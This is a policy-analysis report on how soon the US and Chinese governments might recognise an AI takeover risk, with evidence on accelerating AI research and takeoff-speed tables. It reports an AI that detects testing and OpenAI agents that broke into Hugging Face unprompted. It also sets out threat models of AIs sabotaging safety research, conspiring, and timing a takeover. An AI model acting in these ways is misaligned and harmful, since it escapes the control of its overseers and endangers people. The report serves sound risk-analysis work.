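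Expert warnings are the easiest trigger to produce, and the only one that can come before anything has gone wrong. For years, some of the people most worried about AI avoided giving them. Beall said in May 2025 that many had treated talking to Washington about AGI as an "info hazard" that might speed up the race. He blamed this for how many people there had never heard that AGI could be near, or discounted the idea. By September 2025, about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, were discussing AGI at a meeting in the Capitol. The organisers' report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), records broad agreement that the dangers could be serious even though nobody knew the timing. But officials hear warnings about many things, and few can check this one themselves.

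More officials would be persuaded if they saw a leap in ability. Participants in the Capitol meeting wanted the government to watch for AI that could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. They thought exam scores were a poor guide to these abilities. They also expected the abilities to arrive unevenly, so there may never be a single day when AGI visibly arrives. Officials will probably first notice the abilities that threaten something they already protect, such as banks or military networks.

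An accident could show more directly that AI can act against its developers' wishes. The best example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone telling them to. But an official could see the break-in as one more hacking incident that calls for better computer security.

Every legislator would hear about job losses from angry constituents. But the losses would probably come late, because companies have to deploy AI widely before it replaces many workers, and they would show officials that AI is capable, not that it might seize control. A rival's advance gets attention in Washington at once, but mostly as a reason to speed up. Beall told his audience, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched American models only months old at a tenth of the cost. He separates the contest with China from a second race, of humanity against time,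 and thinks that confusing the two "invites catastrophe".

### What could hide it from them

Officials may also fail to learn what is happening inside the companies. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined an American company whose newest AI speeds up its research tenfold, after the previous model had managed two to three times. National security officials in this story have heard of intelligence explosions and do not dismiss the idea. They simply rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons. Wasil and colleagues then went through the ways in which the government might find out:

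- **Testing.** Government evaluators could measure the model's abilities, but companies chose whether to give them access, and might not do so for models used only in-house. The AI in the story can also tell when someone is testing it.
- **Reporting.** An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report planned training runs and share the results of safety tests. It did not require them to run any tests.
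- **Employees.** Researchers at the company are often the first to see warning signs. The worried ones in the story don't know whom to contact, and ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, whereas much of what worries them is legal.
- **Public information.** Analysts could follow online discussions of AI and watch for sudden large purchases of chips.

Wasil and colleagues thought the government should step in before an intelligence explosion, halting work on the model and securing it within 48 hours of seeing the signs. They therefore wanted officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly. They also proposed a hotline with trained staff, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as at nuclear plants.

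President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties. Access for government testers is still voluntary. Under the arrangements Trump ordered in June 2026, a company can ask the government to assess a model under development. A company that wanted to use a dangerous model only for its own research could therefore say nothing about it.

Better information would not be enough if officials misread it. Beall argues that the United States failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it lacked imagination rather than data. He also found that many members of Congress and officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations thought it was already too late to stop the AI race. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this fatalism from ignorance, since neither leads to action. Waiting for scientists to agree is also risky. Wasil and colleagues point out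 that agreement may not come until an emergency is dangerously close.

### Officials who had heard the argument

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable systems that would fit the term AGI within a few years, and quite likely during Trump's presidency. This was one of the clearest statements on the subject by anyone who has worked in the White House. It means that at least one senior adviser believed AGI was near while he was still in office. The Biden administration had tightened controls on chip exports, founded an AI Safety Institute and imposed the reporting duties. These steps were serious but modest for a government that expected AGI within one presidential term.

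The interview ran under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In a LessWrong thread of the same name, one participant objected that a government is too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated. Another proposed that a government knows about something once it gives it its full attention. The reply was that governments often do this and still miss the critical dynamics of the problem, as Washington largely did in 2026.

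At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance tried to turn the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) recalled with approval a year later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, which sets out the argument about takeover in some detail. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said, because China might not pause.

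Some readers concluded that *AI 2027* had only made the vice president more afraid of China. Others were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause. His answer fits the trust dilemma described earlier, since he objected to the remedy without denying the danger. But answering a hypothetical question is far from saying that AGI is close, and no policy followed from his answer. At the India summit in February 2026, the American delegation was still promoting AI exports and what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) called "the rejection of global governance".

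### The alarm over hacking

Washington's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. They used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

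Anthropic itself decided to restrict the model, but the government soon began making such decisions. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that officials stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 series of models temporarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks feared cyberattacks. This is much closer to how officials usually come to care about a technology than a briefing on superintelligence would be, and it shaped what they did next.

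On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to better defend government computers and told the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws. It also created a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

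The order shows the president accepted that a new model could be a national security problem, but all its tests and thresholds concern hacking. It does not address AGI, automated AI research or loss of control, and one clause rules out using the section on frontier models as a basis for compulsory licences.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards. The administration responded with export controls so sweeping that Anthropic had to take the model off the market. Leicht thinks officials reacted this way because they felt left out of the decision. Over several rounds of talks, Anthropic then demonstrated its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them, and the administration eventually accepted the release.

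This was the most forceful American action of the period. The government made a leading company withdraw its product within days of release, without a new law. But classifiers protect against customers who want help with an attack, and do little about a model that pursues its own aims inside the company that built it. If officials had feared a takeover, they would have wanted to know what Anthropic was using its models for internally and how it would notice if one were deceiving its staff. They may have asked in private, but Leicht's account of the talks is about dangerous requests.

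The government was also giving AI more access to its own systems. In May the Department of War had agreed with eight AI companies to put their models on classified networks, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security presented this as a historic step. A government that feared AI takeover might still do this if it feared falling behind more, but it would be odd for officials to celebrate the step if they thought the models might one day turn on their users.

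### The Accord and the new name

After the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, officials had to deal with AI systems that nobody had told to misbehave. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

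The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes some of the terms. Independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the closest the administration has come to addressing misaligned AI. By signing, Trump accepted that AI can do things its developers did not intend, and that somebody outside the company should check for this.

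Trump did not treat this as an emergency. He called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, though the text allows for later laws or regulations. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He clearly believes AI will be enormously powerful, but he speaks of that power mainly as something for America to have.

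That day he also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new term covers all AI, including systems that nobody would call superhuman. Politico described the change as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Existing legal definitions remain for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

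An American official who talks about superintelligence may therefore mean a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. How often officials used the word was once a crude measure of how seriously they took the idea, but now it shows only whether they follow the order. The name could even delay recognition, because if the government says that superintelligence is already here and things are going well, a warning that it will arrive in two years will sound confused or out of date.

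### Beijing and the United Nations

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

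Nothing comparable has appeared in an American government document. The essay names the actual danger, AI beyond human control, and the process that could quickly bring it about. It is also evidence against Kokotajlo's view in July that China's leaders give little weight to loss of control, or at least suggests that this is changing. But an essay in a party journal shows which ideas officials are allowed to discuss, not necessarily what Xi Jinping believes. China's government also has an interest in stressing the dangers of a race it is losing.

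Beijing's actions are less dramatic. In early November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. These promises fit a government worried about fraud and unreliable products as well as they fit one worried about takeover. At the Capitol meeting in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists heard that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on frontier breakthroughs. If that is still true, Chinese leaders have less reason than American ones to think about AGI every day.

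The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for more than either government has. On 23 November he called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is very short for an agreement among nearly 200 states, so he evidently thinks the matter is urgent. But his call doesn't start the window for the governments that could act. He controls no chips and cannot order any company to stop, and the United States had already rejected global governance of AI outright in February.

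### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and state secrets. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

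On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

This request went further than anything officials had done in June. The June order and the action against Fable 5 governed when a company could release a model, whereas the NSA was now asking companies to stop a line of internal research. Having made this request once, the government could make a similar one about automated AI research. But protecting codes is the NSA's traditional job, and no one has reported that it ordered the companies to stop. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research because nobody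 can assume that discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. Vance had given much the same reason for doubting a pause on AI as a whole.

### Voters who are more worried than their leaders

The American public seems more alarmed than its government. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a concern much closer to takeover than anything in the June order. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, cited by The Straits Times, found that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

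Public opinion of this kind gives politicians more reason to act, especially shortly before an election, than to understand the problem. People can tell a pollster that they are somewhat concerned about extinction and then vote on the price of electricity. A politician who wants only to calm them can sign a voluntary pledge. The companies can also press for optimism. According to the Straits Times report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

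Polls might matter more once officials are half persuaded. A president who wanted to propose a slowdown to China would know that most voters, including most Republicans, already think AI is moving too fast.

### How far recognition has gone

Whether the window has opened depends on how much one asks of officials.

| What counts as recognition | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A senior adviser expects AGI within a few years | Yes, by early 2025 | Unclear |
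| The government takes exceptional action over some danger from AI | Yes, in June 2026, over hacking | No clear case |
| Leaders think AGI is close and dangerous enough to justify exceptional measures | Not shown | Not shown, though the party's journal has printed the argument |
| The government is taking decisive action to prevent a takeover | No | No |

This report uses the definition in the third row, and by that standard neither government has publicly recognised what is coming. Washington has recognised part of it. It believes that AI is immensely powerful and that new models can be dangerous, and it has shown that it will override a leading company within days. But it has not shown that it expects AI able to do nearly all intellectual work, or that it fears losing control to such systems. Beijing has stated the danger more clearly than Washington, but has done less about it in public.

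Counting the alarm over hacking as recognition would make the window look longer than it is. The officials who acted in June 2026 were protecting banks, so nobody has decided to build the 21-month monitoring system used as an example above. If they come to fear takeover only in January 2028, and AI becomes able to take over in January 2030, the window will last 24 months and the system will have 3 months to spare. Counting from June 2026 would make the window 43 months long and the spare time 22 months.

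The pessimists are right that officials have not yet grasped the threat of takeover, but moving from a fear of hacking to a fear of takeover may now be easier than starting from nothing. The NSA already has people who test frontier models. If they also tested whether models can automate AI research or escape from a company's computers, the president would learn far more about takeover than from the present tests.

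Officials' private beliefs could also be ahead of the public evidence. The hacking tests are secret, and so is the framework for reviewing new models, which ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish. Leicht fears that discussion of the largest risks will move entirely into classified meetings. The president could then be convinced for months before anyone outside knew. That would matter most for China, which could not respond to his change of mind without knowing about it.

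Certain acts would be hard to explain unless leaders feared takeover:

- A government requires companies to report on models they use only internally, including how much of their AI research those models do.
- It writes an emergency plan for loss of control, with agreed triggers, and rehearses it. Wasil and colleagues proposed both in 2024, when the United States' National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks at all.
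- The president offers to slow American AI development if China does the same and lets inspectors check.
- Xi or the Politburo warns of losing control of AI in a formal statement, and China then limits training by its own companies or offers to open its data centres.

The offer to China would be the clearest of these signs, because the United States would give up part of its lead and answer the doubt that Vance raised in 2025. Seizing the companies or starting a crash programme would be far more dramatic but much weaker evidence, since a government might do either because it wanted the most powerful weapon first.

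## How fast AI could go from alarming to takeover-capable

Early recognition helps governments only if AI then advances slowly enough for them to act. The main reason to fear faster progress is a feedback loop in AI research. AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. Better systems do this work faster, so the next systems arrive sooner and do it faster still.

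Companies will probably automate their own research before most other work. Ryan Greenblatt, who drew up Plans A to D, gave the reasons in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The companies understand this work best, pay some of the world's highest salaries for it, and think automating it matters more than anything they could sell. He guessed that OpenAI then used about a quarter of its compute to serve customers. A company that had automated its research might use a fifth of its compute to run its AI researchers, three-fifths for their experiments and a fifth for training, leaving very little for customers. Prices would rise, and automation in the rest of the economy could stall or reverse. An official who judged AI progress by the job market might think it was slowing just as research inside the companies sped up.

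### Harder ideas and scarce chips

The speed of the loop depends mainly on how much harder each advance is than the last, and on how much a shortage of chips limits experiments. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. They also have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing one company's chips would think of far more experiments than they could run.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and takes six months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. The time for the next doubling is then:

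Next doubling time = last doubling time × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed)

If only labour matters, twice as many researchers get research done twice as fast. The next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, so it takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long, or 4.5 months instead of 6, and progress accelerates. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of (labour × experiment compute). Twice the labour on the same chips then makes research only 1.41 times as fast. The next doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 1.41 = 1.06 times as long, so progress slows slightly.

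| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Labour and experiments matter equally | 6 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 34 |

If five doublings separate the AI that alarms officials from the AI that could take over, a monitoring system that takes 21 months to set up would be ready three months after the AI that could take over in the first case and 13 months before it in the second. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the chips.

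If the first pattern continued for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. That is impossible, so some limit must eventually stop the explosion. But the limit could lie well beyond takeover-capable AI. Real companies also keep buying chips, and better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. Both would speed up the second case. But new ideas might become harder to find more quickly than in this example. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

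### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

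The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Progress that would have taken two years at the old pace takes about 13 months at 1.9 times the pace, 22 months at 1.1 times and eight months at 2.9 times. The 21-month monitoring system would fit within that time only at the slow end of the range.

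To double overall progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that labour is only one input to better software, and better software is only one source of progress, alongside growth in training compute. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms and post-training methods multiplied that gain by another nine, to about 40-fold a year in all. Doubling that pace, for example, would mean a gain of about 1,640-fold a year (40.5²). If compute still grew 4.5-fold, software would have to supply the remaining 364-fold or so, improving 2.7 times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work about seven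 times as fast (2.7²).

Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten if ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. But on the same figures as before, a shortage of chips would strongly hold back the loop, because quadrupling overall progress would require researchers to work about 37 times as fast, even before ideas got harder. Cotra nevertheless warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

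METR's result may have a less alarming explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models may keep improving at the new pace without accelerating further.

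Most of the gain may instead have come in one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no later acceleration. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted the data quite well with a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. At that rate, progress that used to take two years would take about 15 months, which is still too little time for the monitoring system.

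Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The result is still strong evidence that progress at a leading company sped up, but much weaker evidence of how progress will continue.

### A threshold based on expectations

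Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

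In early November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic's statement is a forecast, not a second measurement. The company can see the redacted evidence, but a company selling shares also has a reason to make its technology sound like it is improving quickly.

The word "expects" may be the most useful part of the policy for governments. A trigger that required a sustained, observed doubling would go off only after months of faster progress, leaving governments less time to act before AI could take over. A trigger based on expectations can go off earlier, but with more false alarms.

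### OpenAI's prediction scores

OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly models predict text they have not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

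If that rate continued, large gains could come within months. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. But no one knows what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

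A ratio of seven also exaggerates how unusual the recent pace is. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. As Mowshowitz notes, it then hardly changed for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. The slow average before 2026 therefore combines a quick fall with a long period of little change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed this and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and AI need not have contributed much. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

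Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Models can therefore become much more dangerous while the loss stays flat, as they did between 2023 and 2025.

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out drawbacks of basing limits on loss. One drawback, Lorica explains, is that companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.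 An official who relied on loss alone could fail to notice that AI was close to being able to take over.

### What the models still do badly

A faster pace on well-specified tasks does not necessarily mean that AI can run the whole research loop. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

Progress can double even while people still choose the questions and AI does most of the coding and testing. Anthropic described this division of labour in an essay earlier in 2026, reporting that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

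As long as people have to supply that judgement, they limit how fast the loop can run. If AI learns to supply it, progress could speed up suddenly, and scores on well-specified tasks might give little warning.

### Forecasts of the interval

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model uses two milestones on either side of this change. One is the automated coder described earlier, and the other is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

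Much of the change came from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also decided that an automated coder would need to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks. With a four-month doubling time, this lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

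Their medians for the top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the interval between the two milestones hardly changed. If an automated coder is what alarms officials, the window comes earlier under the new forecast but isn't much shorter. Lifland's later estimate for *AI 2040* put about a year between AI that replaces programmers and takeover-capable AI in a race. Adding that year to the April medians puts takeover-capable AI in mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2031 for Lifland.

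The forecasters expected events to move more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In April they judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the nine months between the scenario's superhuman coder and the last month of human control would take about 14 months. By November, Mowshowitz thought METR's result put the acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast had also moved earlier by his November debate with Erdil.

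Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted that debate, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, which leaves perhaps one or two years between those milestones. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had gone from struggling with hard mathematics to solving famous open problems.

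AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can often score the result, for example by measuring loss. But a model can check a proof with little compute, whereas a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one that costs millions of dollars. So even if new ideas in AI research came very quickly, testing them would still have to wait for chips.

### From research to control

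An AI that outperforms every AI researcher still has to turn that ability into power. Greenblatt called how much intellectual work helps with a takeover "a big source of disagreement" and described several broad routes an AI could take.

Some routes to takeover require AI far beyond human ability. Such AIs might invent technologies that quickly give them military superiority, or persuade people on a large scale to act against their own interests, though Greenblatt was unsure whether such persuasion was possible. These routes need the research loop to produce large gains in AI ability, so a shortage of chips would delay them.

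Other routes to takeover need AIs only around human level that work fast and coordinate well. AIs might attack humanity once they no longer needed it, or turn on people after governments had built large autonomous armies to compete with each other. The route Greenblatt found most plausible involves hardly any conflict. People keep giving the AIs more computers, factories and authority because everything seems to be going well, while the AIs quietly distort the safety research that would reveal the danger.

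AI's dependence on people could make the window much longer than the speed of research suggests. AIs need electricity, new chips and somebody to repair the machines. An AI that got rid of its human workers would lose these unless it had enough robots or enough people willing to work for it. Robots take time to build, and Greenblatt had not worked out how quickly their numbers would grow. If the research took six months and building enough robots then took another two years, the window would last two and a half years.

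An AI that can get people to work for it does not have to wait for robots before taking over. The time governments have to act also ends when people can no longer prevent a takeover, which could be well before AIs control much industry. If AIs write most of a company's code and oversee the training of their own successors, the staff may no longer be able to correct them, even if every factory in the country still has human workers.

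Greenblatt thought AIs might find large conspiracies easier than humans do, because they would not have to recruit people who might betray them. This argument applies best to copies of one model, since systems from rival companies might have different aims and report on each other. A world with several equally capable models could therefore be harder to take over than one with a single leading model.

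Whether AIs share goals would also affect how much warning governments get. An AI that expects to gain power over time has a reason to wait. An AI has a reason to attempt a takeover early, when it is more likely to fail, if it expects people to improve their defences or expects to be replaced by a rival or successor with other goals. A failed attempt could convince officials who had ignored forecasts that the danger is real. If the AIs share a goal and lose little by waiting, there may be no such attempt.

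### What each speed means for the window

The table below uses three illustrative lengths for the time between AI that could alarm officials and AI that could take over. For each, it compares the 21-month monitoring system with an emergency order that takes five months, assuming officials are convinced either at the start of that period or halfway through it.

| Takeoff | Officials convinced | Window | Five-month order | 21-month monitoring system |
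|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (8 years) | At the start | 96 months | 91 months to spare | 75 months to spare |
| Slow (8 years) | Halfway | 48 months | 43 months to spare | 27 months to spare |
| Middle (2 years) | At the start | 24 months | 19 months to spare | 3 months to spare |
| Middle (2 years) | Halfway | 12 months | 7 months to spare | 9 months late |
| Fast (6 months) | At the start | 6 months | 1 month to spare | 15 months late |
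| Fast (6 months) | Halfway | 3 months | 2 months late | 18 months late |

In a slow takeoff, officials can recognise the danger years late and still complete both the monitoring system and the emergency order. In a fast takeoff, they cannot finish the monitoring system in time unless most of it already exists, and even the emergency order works only if they are convinced almost immediately. The date of recognition matters most for the monitoring system in the middle case, where a few months' delay determines whether it is ready in time. Lifland expects an interval of roughly one year in a race, which falls between the middle and fast cases.

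The halfway rows also overstate the time left for officials who respond to what AI can do, because later advances take less time in an accelerating takeoff. In the earlier example of five doublings, suppose officials become convinced after the third, with two-fifths of the progress still ahead. If labour and experiments matter equally, almost 15 months remain, which is enough for the emergency order. If only labour matters, less than four and a half months remain, and the order comes too late.

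## How long governments take to act

To put a working safeguard against dangerous AI in place, a government has to notice what AI can do, decide how to respond, obtain the legal authority and carry out the decision. Noticing comes before recognition, so a government that notices late has less time left before AI becomes able to take over. The other three stages use up that time. State capacity, a government's practical ability to do all this, therefore affects both how much time it has and how much it needs.

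Suppose AI reaches an alarming level in January 2028 and becomes able to take over 24 months later. The delays below are invented, but both columns are plausible.

| Stage | Slow government | Able government |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 9 months | 2 months |
| Deciding | 4 months | 1 month |
| Authorising | 6 months | 1 month |
| Carrying out | 12 months | 9 months |
| Window (24 months minus noticing) | 15 months | 22 months |
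| Result | 7 months late | 11 months to spare |

The able government does the actual work only three months faster. It gains the other 15 months before the work begins.

### Noticing: staff and tools

Companies see a new model's abilities before the government does, and the government has few people who could interpret the evidence. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies far behind. The causes of the gap include a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing and old computer systems. Officials also have little reason to experiment, because they risk blame for a failure and gain little from a success.

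Suppose an agency's tools are always a year behind the best ones. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, the agency's tools handle tasks half as long as the best tools do. If it doubles every four months, they handle tasks only an eighth as long.

The figures date from early 2025, and at least the military has moved faster since then. Forethought also warns that a government that has delayed using AI might rush to adopt it during a crisis, with little time for testing. Officials might then depend on the systems they were trying to control, as they do at the end of *AI 2027*. Forethought suggests preparing emergency teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice.

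In its report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year and about 184 staff. CAISI is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Even with that many staff, it would be small compared with the industry. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, about seven times CAISI's proposed staff, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development.

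IFP calls the sum a minimum and thinks CAISI's independence matters more. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside the companies. Having staff there would shorten the first stage most, because officials would no longer have to wait for a company to inform them.

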